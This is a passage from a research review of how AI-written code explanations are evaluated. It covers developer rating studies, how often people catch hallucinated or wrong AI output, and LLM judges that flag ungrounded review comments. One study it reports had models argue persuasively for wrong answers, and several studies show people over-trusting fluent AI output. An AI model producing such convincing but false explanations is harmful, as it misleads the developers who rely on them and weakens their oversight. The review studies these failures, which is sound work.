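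One way to make references more reliable is to collect several per item, as is usual in machine translation, and give credit for matching any of them. In LiveNLI, the variety of words in the explanations for a given label levelled off after about five explanations, which suggests a rough target. However, explanations can differ in wording but give the same reason, and extra authors don't help if they share a mistake. Five developers who had all read the same outdated pull request would probably all mention the monthly import.

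Another option is to have experts write the references using the project's records. Experts can write good explanations, and in one experiment their error messages beat GPT-4's. Hiring experts would cost too much for Funcom's two million functions, but not for a study of a few dozen snippets.

A third option is to treat the reference as evidence rather than a template. A person or an LLM judge can use it as a list of facts and check whether the explanation contradicts any of them or omits an essential one. Wording then doesn't matter, and under the truth criterion that Valjakka and colleagues define, an extra claim doesn't count against the explanation if it is true. An outdated fact in the reference will still mislead the judge. Some LLM judges avoid that risk by working without a reference, but then they can't mark an explanation down for omitting a reason that nobody recorded.

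Nevo and colleagues had good reason not to score their insights by similarity to a human text, but they could still have used human explanations in this third way. Their study was small and the maintainers were already taking part, so each maintainer could have written a sentence or two on why the code exists before seeing the system's insight. The team could then have counted how often an insight missed the main reason. Maintainers may overlook that omission when they read an explanation that sounds plausible.

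## Do developers' ratings show that an explanation helps them?

Researchers can evaluate explanations with the people who would use them, as Nevo and colleagues did with their maintainers, instead of writing an answer key. What they learn depends on what they ask those people to do. The table applies four common measures to the leap-year function with its special case for 1900.

| Measure | Example | What it captures |
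|---|---|---|
| Agreement rating | "This explanation is clear", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | How the explanation strikes a reader |
| Pairwise preference | "Which of these two explanations would you rather have?" | Which one a reader likes better, even if both are poor |
| Comprehension questions | "What does the function return for 1900, and why?" | What a reader has understood |
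| Task performance | Simplify the function without breaking anything that depends on it | Whether a reader can do the job, and how fast |

Ratings and preferences are easy to collect, and they matter because developers will ignore explanations they dislike. But they aren't checked against a correct answer. Developers might well prefer an explanation that wrongly describes the special case as obsolete over a more cautious one, and discover the mistake only when the auditors next open the old files.

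Unlike ratings, comprehension questions and tasks have right answers, but they are harder to design. If a question is too easy, everybody gets it right with or without the explanation. People's programming skill also varies so much that it can hide the explanation's effect.

According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025), the most popular way to measure how well people understand a program is to ask them for information about it. The review also lists ratings of how confident people are in their own understanding. These are easy to confuse with the ratings in the table, which measure what people think of the explanation.

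### A study built on ratings

Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on developers' opinions in *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software. When a run fails, a developer has to find the cause in a log that can be over 20,000 lines long. The team collected 348 failure logs from active JavaScript projects, chose ten that represented different kinds of failure, and used Meta's Llama 3 70B to explain each one.

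The researchers invited 811 developers who had recently contributed to such projects, and 31 took part. They saw each log next to its explanation and rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Five of the statements concerned correctness:

| Statement, in short | Agreement |
|---|---|
| It accurately reflects the failure's details and context | 82.6% |
| It is unlikely to mislead | 78.2% |
| It accurately diagnoses the failure | 78.4% |
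| It contains nothing inappropriate or incorrect | 83.5% |
| Its diagnostic reasoning is sound | 87.1% |

The other five covered helpfulness, clarity, next steps, fit to the developer's needs, and confidence in the diagnosis. Agreement with these ranged from 74.9% to 82.7%. Participants also answered two open questions, about what makes an explanation valuable and how to improve these explanations. The most common theme, in 27% of the answers, was context, such as links to documentation. Some participants wanted less text, and one called instructions like "Edit the file" superfluous.

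Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues report that over 80% of developers rated the explanations positively for correctness on simpler or smaller logs, but the positive share was slightly below 80% for two of the five correctness statements. The figures probably aren't shares of developers, since no whole number of people out of 31 gives 82.6%. They are more likely shares of all the ratings, with each developer contributing up to ten. Ten ratings from one lenient developer are weaker evidence than one rating each from ten developers.

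It is also unclear how well the participants could judge correctness. They had the log, which many users of such a tool would not read in full. But the survey did not ask them to repair anything, so they never found out whether a diagnosis was right. One participant pointed out that a developer could easily try a recommendation and see whether it resolves the failure. The team's definition of correctness also includes inspiring confidence, which a wrong explanation can do too.

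Other features of the study probably pushed the ratings up. All ten statements are favourable to the explanation, so participants who tend to agree with any statement would rate it highly. Only about 4% of the invited developers took part, and those interested in AI tools may have been more likely to accept. The mix of participants also affected the ratings, since those who used automated building and releasing in their main work gave a median score of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the rest.

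Most participants in the study found these explanations plausible and readable, which is useful to know before building such a tool. To learn whether the explanations help anyone fix a failed run, researchers have to measure repairs as well as opinions.

### When people like an explanation but do no better

Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, measured both. They gave 106 first-year students six short programs in the language C, each with one error. The students saw one of three messages for each program:

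- The standard message from GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run).
- An explanation that Santos had written by hand.
- An explanation by GPT-4, which followed the compiler's message and ended with a corrected copy of the whole program.

Every student saw each type of message twice, and the researchers varied which message went with which program. After each program, the students rated how understandable and useful the message was. Compared with the compiler's messages, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.69 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2, and the handwritten ones 1.27 points higher.

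The repair times were less favourable to GPT-4. The table gives the difference in median time compared with the compiler's message, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Error in the program | With GPT-4's explanation | With the handwritten explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command for defining a constant | 5 seconds faster | 44 seconds faster* |
| Reserved word used as a name | 29 seconds faster* | 63 seconds faster* |
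| Missing function parameter | 15 seconds slower* | 1 second faster |
| Missing curly brace | 51 seconds faster | 122 seconds faster* |
| Change to a constant | 6 seconds faster | 53 seconds faster* |

In the sixth task, where the program had the two sides of an assignment swapped, the type of message made no significant difference. Across the six tasks, GPT-4's explanations did better than the compiler's messages in one and worse in another. The handwritten explanations did better than both in four.

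Inaccuracy can't account for GPT-4's poor results, because Santos and Becker found no major errors in its explanations, and all six proposed the same fix as the handwritten ones. The handwritten explanations were shorter, though, and 88% of responses described their length as just right. Santos and Becker also suggest that some students may have read only the compiler's message at the top of GPT-4's explanation. The person who wrote the handwritten explanations had also prepared the faulty programs, which gave those explanations an unusual advantage.

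The students gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most, so their opinions had some value, but they misjudged the gap between GPT-4 and the compiler. Santos and Becker write that students "preferred" GPT-4's messages, but the paper reports ratings of separate messages, not choices between two.

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar pattern with 103 people recruited online. Each participant had up to three attempts to repair one of four short Python programs. Some saw Python's standard error message, and others saw a version rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The rewrite was either a "pragmatic" hint of about 20 to 25 words or a "contingent" explanation of three to five sentences that also discussed what the programmer had probably intended. Hidden tests checked whether the repair worked.

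Participants rated the short hints as less mentally demanding, simpler in vocabulary and less authoritative in tone than the standard messages. The longer explanations also improved some ratings, but the more skilled participants found them wordy. Neither style made a statistically significant difference for the better in how many people repaired the program or how long they took.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding instead of repair. Twenty students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with access to Google's Gemini chatbot. After each piece, they answered four multiple-choice questions without the chatbot. They averaged 3.22 correct answers for code they had read with it and 3.23 for code they had read without it.

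The researchers also measured mental effort while the students worked. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the tasks with AI, even after the team excluded the time students spent typing to the chatbot. They were still 6.9% longer during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. Yet the students did not report a significant difference in effort on the questionnaires.

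White and colleagues think the students were reading the code and checking the chatbot's explanation of it at the same time. That fits what some students described, but extra effort isn't necessarily bad, because it can also come from engaging more closely with the code. But about a quarter of the students' comments described reading the AI's explanation instead of the code.

### Why a null result does not show that there is no effect

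A null result means the difference between two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the results above are too imprecise to prove that AI explanations don't help.

The repair rates from Moraru and colleagues are a good example. Adding up their results for the four programs gives these totals:

| Message | Repaired the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 of 35 | 60% |
| Short hint | 25 of 35 | 71% |
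| Longer explanation | 24 of 33 | 73% |

The repair rate was 11 percentage points higher among people who saw the short hint than among those who saw the standard message. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, which is not in the paper, runs from about 10 points lower to 32 points higher, so the data are compatible with some harm, no effect or a large benefit. An 11-point improvement would be worthwhile, but a study with 35 people per group would usually fail to detect it.

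Similarly, in Santos and Becker's study, students who had to find a missing brace were 51 seconds faster with GPT-4's explanation than with the compiler's message. This gap was larger than in the task where GPT-4's advantage was statistically significant, but repair times varied so much that chance could easily have produced it. Their comparison of handwritten explanations with GPT-4's is more reliable because the same result appeared in four tasks.

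A test that is too easy can also hide a benefit. In the study by White and colleagues, students got all four questions right in 58% of the tasks without AI, so an explanation had little room to improve their scores. The researchers therefore treat their result as a lack of evidence for a benefit, not as evidence that AI gives none. Their finding about self-reported effort needs the same caution, because 20 students may be too few to reveal a modest change.

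Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game. Half used an AI agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. All the students then extended their own game with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent scored about 4 points higher out of 100 on the extension, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Their analysis suggests that the agent gave students better code to start from but left them understanding it less, and that these effects roughly offset each other.

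### Evidence that explanations and self-ratings can be informative

Other studies have found benefits. Moraru and colleagues cite a large randomised 2024 study by Wang, Mitchell and Piech, in which GPT-generated error messages reduced repeated runs and further attempts among people learning Python. The study took place in a real introductory course, so its result deserves at least as much weight as a null result from a short experiment.

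The way a tool presents its explanations may also matter. Qiao and colleagues describe Ivie, a tool by Yan, Hwang and colleagues that places short explanations beside newly generated code. In a 2024 lab study, programmers did better on comprehension questions with Ivie than with another tool for understanding code. Because both groups had help, this is evidence for Ivie's way of presenting explanations but doesn't show how much better people do with an explanation than without one.

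There is also evidence that people can judge their own understanding fairly well. After building their game, the students in Balepur and colleagues' study rated how well they understood its code, then answered 12 questions about it. Students who gave themselves higher ratings tended to score higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Some of this relationship reflects the difference between agent users and chatbot users, since agent users both reported weaker understanding and scored lower. For instance, when shown two equivalent snippets, agent users picked the one from their own game 59% of the time, compared with 96% for chatbot users.

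In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 participants, including students and professional developers, to write one piece of Java code by themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone and 80% in the code they had written with AI.

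Before searching for the errors, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood each piece of code. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error found, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from roughly 1% to 35%. The ratings were also too coarse to show a difference between the two pieces for most participants, since 18 of the 33 gave both the same score, often the maximum.

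### What explains the disagreement?

One likely reason is that rating a message is different from rating your own understanding. People can find a message pleasant to read and still not know what to change. Asking whether they understand the code makes them think about what they could do with it. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent for future work because it was quick and easy, but recognised that it had left them with a weaker grasp of their code. Their self-ratings were a reasonable guide to their understanding, which their preference would not have been.

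It would be risky to rely only on people's own ratings of whether an explanation helped them understand. In both studies of self-rated understanding, the participants had spent time building the code, so they had plenty of experience to draw on. Neither study tested explanations of unfamiliar code. Someone who has read a convincing but false explanation may feel that they understand the code very well, and people often fail to notice such errors.

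Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task, because the explanation must supply something the reader lacks. In one of the four programs that Moraru and colleagues used, Python's own message pointed to the wrong line. Only 3 of the 9 people who saw that message repaired the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewritten version. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that explanations help most when the ordinary message is misleading. In Santos and Becker's study, students fixed 98% of the errors, so an explanation could do little except save time.

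Skill may also matter. In Moraru and colleagues' study, the more skilled participants repaired 68% of the programs with the standard message and 90% with the longer explanation, while the less skilled repaired 46% and 42%. This evidence is thin, because each percentage comes from no more than 22 people. If the pattern is real, beginners may struggle to act even on a good explanation, and results from first-year students could understate the benefit to working developers.

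There is somewhat better evidence that the length and placement of an explanation are causes. Santos and Becker's handwritten and GPT-4 explanations recommended the same fixes, but the handwritten ones worked better. Ivie's explanations were also short and appeared close to the code, while White and colleagues' students had to consult a chatbot on a second screen.

### How much depends on the model?

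Most of these studies used models that were already old or small when the results came out.

| Study | Model | What it gave participants |
|---|---|---|
| Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Prepared explanations of failed runs |
| Santos and Becker | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Prepared explanations with corrected code |
| Moraru and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Prepared rewrites of error messages |
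| White and colleagues | Gemini, through its public website | A chatbot to consult while reading code |
| Balepur and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Direct edits to code, or short snippets |
| Oertel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | A chatbot to consult while writing code |

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any model version named here. They would probably diagnose the hardest failures better, such as those with long, messy logs, where ratings of Llama 3's explanations varied most. But a more accurate model would not necessarily close the gap between people's opinions of explanations and their performance with them. In Santos and Becker's study, GPT-4's explanations were already correct, and students still gained little from them. A newer model would have to explain the same fix in a way that students could use more quickly.

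Coding agents can now repair many simple errors, such as a missing brace, by themselves. How fast a developer can fix such an error with the help of an explanation therefore matters less than whether the developer can tell if the agent's repair is right. None of these experiments measured how explanations affect that judgment.

None of them tested explanations of why code exists, either. The insights that Nevo and colleagues showed to maintainers were of this kind, but the maintainers may have already known the reasons. A more direct test of whether such an insight helps would be to give the leap-year function to developers who are new to the project, show half of them the insight, and ask them all whether the two lines for 1900 can safely be deleted.

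## How often do developers notice that an explanation is wrong?

Nevo and colleagues relied on maintainers to detect hallucinations and report that no maintainer found one. The value of this result depends on how often the maintainers would have noticed a hallucination if there had been one.

A checker, whether a person or an LLM judge, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Checker flags the explanation | Checker passes the explanation |
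|---|---|---|
| It contains a hallucination | Caught | Missed |
| It is sound | False alarm | Correctly passed |

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated explanations that a checker catches, and specificity is the share of sound explanations that the checker passes. Suppose a maintainer reads 100 explanations, 20 of which contain a hallucination. They flag 12 of those 20, and they also flag 8 of the 80 sound ones and pass the other 72. Their sensitivity is 12/20, or 60%, and their specificity is 72/80, or 90%.

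Neither number means much without the other. A maintainer who passes everything has perfect specificity but will report no hallucinations however many there are. One who flags everything has perfect sensitivity and is no help to anyone. For this reason *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, recommends scoring false alarms as well as caught errors. It uses a formula from signal detection theory that separates people's ability to tell wrong from right from their readiness to call something wrong:

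d′ = z(share of wrong items flagged) − z(share of right items flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, however often they answer "wrong". A checker with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer correctly judges about 69% of the correct explanations and about 69% of the wrong ones.

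### Programmers judging precise claims

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. Each assertion in the study was a claim about what a function returns, so the researchers could check whether it was right.

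The study used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion generated by older GPT models. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four comments in plain English. One comment described the assertion exactly, one added a condition, one left a condition out, and one did both. This made ten versions of every function. Each participant judged ten items, deciding whether the assertion correctly described the function and rating their confidence from 0 to 5.

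One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed, its incorrect assertion is:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

This assertion is wrong because it counts how often an element appears in the result, not in list `a`. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. It looks right because it mentions both lists, sorting and a count of one. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as right.

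No other function had such a wide gap. Overall, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions (specificity) and 49.0% of the incorrect ones (sensitivity). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

The programmers flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions and only 26% of the correct ones, so they weren't just guessing. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds apart. With the same ability and no bias towards either answer, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. Their poor detection was therefore due partly to reluctance to call an assertion wrong and partly to limited ability. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces,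 but the experiment included no human-written assertions, so it can't show whether the source mattered.

Detection also varied greatly between errors. For a bracket-matching function, 82% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one. An average of 49% could therefore be far too high or too low for a particular kind of mistake.

### What comments did to the programmers' judgment

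The researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but on average comments made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants were right 54.3% of the time when a comment left out a condition, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, yet they were more confident with the incomplete comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). An incomplete comment may be hard to distrust because everything it mentions is true.

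The loss of accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence (p = 0.005). It was statistically significant only when compared with exact comments, and only narrowly (p = 0.037, where the usual cut-off is 0.05), and this was one of several comparisons the team made. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports a separate experiment with 173 programmers, in which AI-written comments influenced how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise.

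To learn why people missed errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They mostly read the English description first and then checked it against the code. They often compared the function and the assertion clause by clause. This works well when a clause is missing. For example, one participant soon noticed that an assertion never required its inputs to be whole numbers. But it works badly for the shared-elements assertion, because every requirement seems to have a matching clause.

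Trying a sample input would have exposed that error. But in 14 of the 18 cases where a counterexample helped participants reject an assertion, they were confirming an existing suspicion. Participants used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong.

The same habit could lead readers to accept a false explanation. Suppose an explanation of the leap-year function says that century years are leap years unless they are divisible by 400. It mentions the right numbers and an exception, so a reader who checks for those parts may not notice that the rule is backwards.

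Participants in this study judged the assertions, not the comments, so the 49% figure does not measure how often programmers notice a wrong explanation.

### Wrong answers that read well

In an older study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested people on answers in prose. They collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. ChatGPT was using GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so that error rate is out of date.

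The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to assess ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time (a sensitivity of 61%). The paper doesn't give the number of judgments behind this figure, but it can't have been large, since 12 people worked for 20 minutes each.

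Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between missing an error and knowing the topic, though 12 participants are too few to rule one out. Participants often missed errors that they could have confirmed only by running code or reading long documentation.

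Students also struggled to find errors made by a later model, OpenAI's o1. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students had to identify three errors in o1's solution to an electrical power problem. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. In total, the group found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. Checkers are unlikely to catch a mistake they also make themselves. One student had first solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as the model, and didn't know how to continue.

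An explanation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 argue for wrong answers to common-sense questions. Readers' average rating of how convincing those answers were rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. With two other models, it rose by 0.1 or less. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, which developers who ask for an explanation normally don't do.

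### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, not developers, and judged AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, since anyone who can solve it doesn't need the explanation.

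Each participant saw eight answers, exactly four of which were wrong. The researchers fixed this number because their main measure, false trust, depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the reader. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so with a nearly perfect AI it would be low and every kind of explanation would seem to work. Suppose readers accept 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, 44% of the answers they accept will be wrong. If only 5% are wrong, false trust drops to about 4%, even though the readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

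The table gives the results for the five groups of 25 people. The d′ values are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (sensitivity) | Right answers accepted (specificity) | d′ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 60.4% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 42.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 67.7% | 0.54 | 40.9% |
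| A summary of the model's reasoning | 49.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 46.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fully support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning told right from wrong about as well as people who saw both sides, and the group with no explanation had the highest false trust. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but it raised acceptance of right answers more, from 60% to 74%.

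Showing both sides produced the highest sensitivity, 11 percentage points above the one-sided argument. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 95% interval for the difference, which is not in the paper, runs from about −3 to +25 points, even if every judgment is treated as independent. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

The study gives another reason to be wary of helpfulness ratings. When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

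### Asking people to mark hallucinations

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to that of the maintainers in the IBM study, who were reading explanations rather than exam answers. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, they showed 29 university students explanations of how an AI agent behaved in a simulated rescue mission, where it moved between rooms to clear rubble or treat victims. The students had to mark any false information or illogical reasoning.

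The explanations that students marked as hallucinated did not significantly coincide with those that were. The odds that a student marked an explanation were 1.62 times as high if it contained a hallucination, but this estimate is very imprecise. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10. If the students marked 20% of the sound explanations, they could have marked anywhere from 6% to 71% of the hallucinated ones. The study therefore leaves open whether people can detect hallucinations, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that "humans cannot reliably detect hallucinations".

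In follow-up interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, yet liked it at least as much as a better one because it could have been valid for an agent with a different strategy. Similarly, a developer might accept an invented reason for a piece of code because similar code is often written for that reason.

### Maintainers reading about their own code

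No published study appears to have measured how often maintainers notice hallucinations in explanations of their own code. In the experiments by Kaufman, Kabir, Palod and their colleagues and in *VArsity*, people caught roughly 40% to 60% of errors on average, but they were judging material they hadn't written. Maintainers could plausibly do better or worse than that.

Maintainers' main advantage is that they know the particular code. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers were more accurate, but general experience is different from already knowing the answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Among people who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for the rest. The 80% figure is probably based on few judgments, since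 the researchers had chosen problems that most participants couldn't solve.

Even maintainers will find some claims easier to check than others. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students mostly mentioned invented citations and facts, and suggests that these are the easiest errors to verify, not necessarily the most common. A maintainer would probably notice a false claim about what a function does more often than a false reason for a decision a former colleague made years ago.

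Expectations also affect whether people notice errors. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave job applicants a coding task in which a simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake in their own code when the result was unexpected. A maintainer may similarly overlook a false explanation that matches what they already assumed.

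Maintainers may also check less carefully than people in an experiment, who are told to judge every item. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 survey respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that developers are prone to accept generated descriptions of their own changes without checking them, though it doesn't measure how often they do.

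On the other hand, maintainers have to live with their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. But stricter standards don't guarantee better detection. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, and developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

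Records from real projects offer indirect evidence. Gong and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 28.3% of AI agents' pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This gap may not mean that maintainers usually notice the mismatch, because more than half of the mismatched requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 8 of its 234. They accepted 62% of the other agents' mismatched requests (107 of 172), compared with a little over 82% of those agents' remaining requests.

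The link persisted when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent and the size of the change, but we can't tell from it what the maintainers noticed. Some descriptions were placeholders, which a maintainer could reject without checking any claim. A maintainer might also notice that a description was false and accept the change anyway because the code was good.

Nevo and colleagues asked the maintainers about accuracy, which gave them some reason to look for errors. The maintainers' sensitivity could still have been well above 60% or below 40%. The team could have estimated it by planting a few known errors among the insights.

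## Can explanations be checked automatically without a reference?

Checking explanations by hand is slow and error-prone. The programmers who labelled bug-fix explanations for Nguyen Tung and colleagues spent about three minutes on each one, even though they could see the developer's own fix. Companies that generate thousands of explanations tend to rely on software instead. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*, and those from industry said automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text.

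Without a reference, an automatic check must compare the explanation with something else, such as the judge's reading of the code, the material the model received, the model's other answers, or the code after a deliberate change.

### Asking a model for a rating

The simplest method is to show an LLM the code and the explanation and ask for a score. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) tests this on short summaries of functions, with and without a human-written reference in the prompt. It compares the scores with people's ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

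| Score | Correlation with people's overall ratings |
|---|---|
| Best word-matching score | 0.31 |
| Best score based on similarity of meaning | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with the reference | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus, without the reference | 0.46 |

Removing the reference made no significant difference to Claude's performance. On another dataset, a poor reference made the word-matching and meaning-based scores much less reliable, while the reliability of the LLM ratings declined less. That makes sense because an LLM can read the code and doesn't have to depend on a bad comment. Claude's lead over the best meaning-based score was not significant.

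An older study, *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), reported a much higher correlation for GPT-4, 0.82 both with and without a reference. This probably reflects how the study was set up rather than GPT-4 being a far better judge. The team averaged the ratings of 15 people, which removes much of the noise. The summaries also came from older models that sometimes produced near-gibberish, such as "unmarks notification session ( a name a for a", and ranking that below a sensible sentence is easier than telling two fluent explanations apart.

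A rating also mixes several qualities together. When Robinson and Kummerfeld asked Claude to rate accuracy, completeness and conciseness separately, the scores barely changed. Asked about conciseness, it sometimes complained that a summary was incorrect. A low score therefore doesn't tell a developer whether the explanation contains a hallucination, and a high score doesn't rule one out. Wu and colleagues give this example:

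```java
public void poln(Object o) throws IOException {
    po(o.toString());
    pln();
}
```

ChatGPT wrote that the function converts an object to text and prints it, followed by a new line. The LLM judge gave this summary full marks for consistency with the code, but the code doesn't show what `po` and `pln` do. The summary may well be true, but ChatGPT guessed it from the names, and the judge probably did the same.

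A judge is most likely to share the writer's guesses when the same model does both jobs. Claude gave the highest rating to 92.7% of its own summaries. Many may have deserved it, since short functions are easy to describe. GPT-4o showed no such favouritism and ranked the systems built on GPT-4 lowest. Robinson and Kummerfeld still recommend using LLM ratings alongside a meaning-based score. Their judges were 2024 models, and current ones would probably read code better.

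### Checking claims against the supplied material

A groundedness check tests only whether the supplied material supports each claim. The IBM judge works this way, and so does a system that Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues tested at the software company Atlassian (*HalluJudge*, 2026). The Atlassian system compares an AI reviewer's comment on a proposed code change with the diff, a listing of the lines added and removed. A comment counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is not supported by the diff.

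In the team's example, a code change replaces a call that waits for a user's record with one that doesn't wait. The AI reviewer warns of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input. The change doesn't touch any database commands, although the warning sounds responsible.

The team tried four prompts: a direct request for a score, the same request with five worked examples, a sequence of reasoning steps, and a "tree of thoughts". The last prompt has the model generate arguments for and against the comment fitting the diff, match each claim to specific lines, check whether the comment goes beyond the change, and then weigh the results. Researchers had marked 32 of the 143 comments in the test set as hallucinated.

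The main measure was F1, calculated from precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge that flagged all 143 comments would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 22% and its F1 only 0.37. Gemini 3 with the tree-of-thoughts prompt did best, with 0.85 for precision, recall and F1. The direct request scored 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per comment, roughly two-thirds the price of the tree-of-thoughts prompt. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the prompt.

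No whole number out of 32 gives a recall of 0.85, so the scores are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments. If so, the judge caught between 18 and 25 of the 32 hallucinated comments (56% to 78%), depending on how the team averaged the scores.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that 67% of the judge's assessments agreed with developers' preferences. This figure averages the share of passed comments that had received a thumbs-up from a developer (69%) and the share of comments with a thumbs-up that the judge passed (65%). But developers had given a thumbs-up to 66% of all the comments they rated, so a judge that passed the same number of comments at random would have averaged about 65%. The result is therefore almost no evidence for the judge. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because developers may like a comment for reasons unrelated to groundedness. Used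 as a filter, though, the judge would have removed about a third of the comments that developers liked.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, tested signals that don't require a judge to read the text. They used three small models to generate commit messages and review comments for code changes, then labelled the results by hand. Between 43% and 47% of the review comments contained hallucinations, as did 14% to 22% of the commit messages. The researchers then calculated 26 scores for each text, such as a model's confidence in its words, the text's similarity to the code, and how strongly the changed lines influenced the output.

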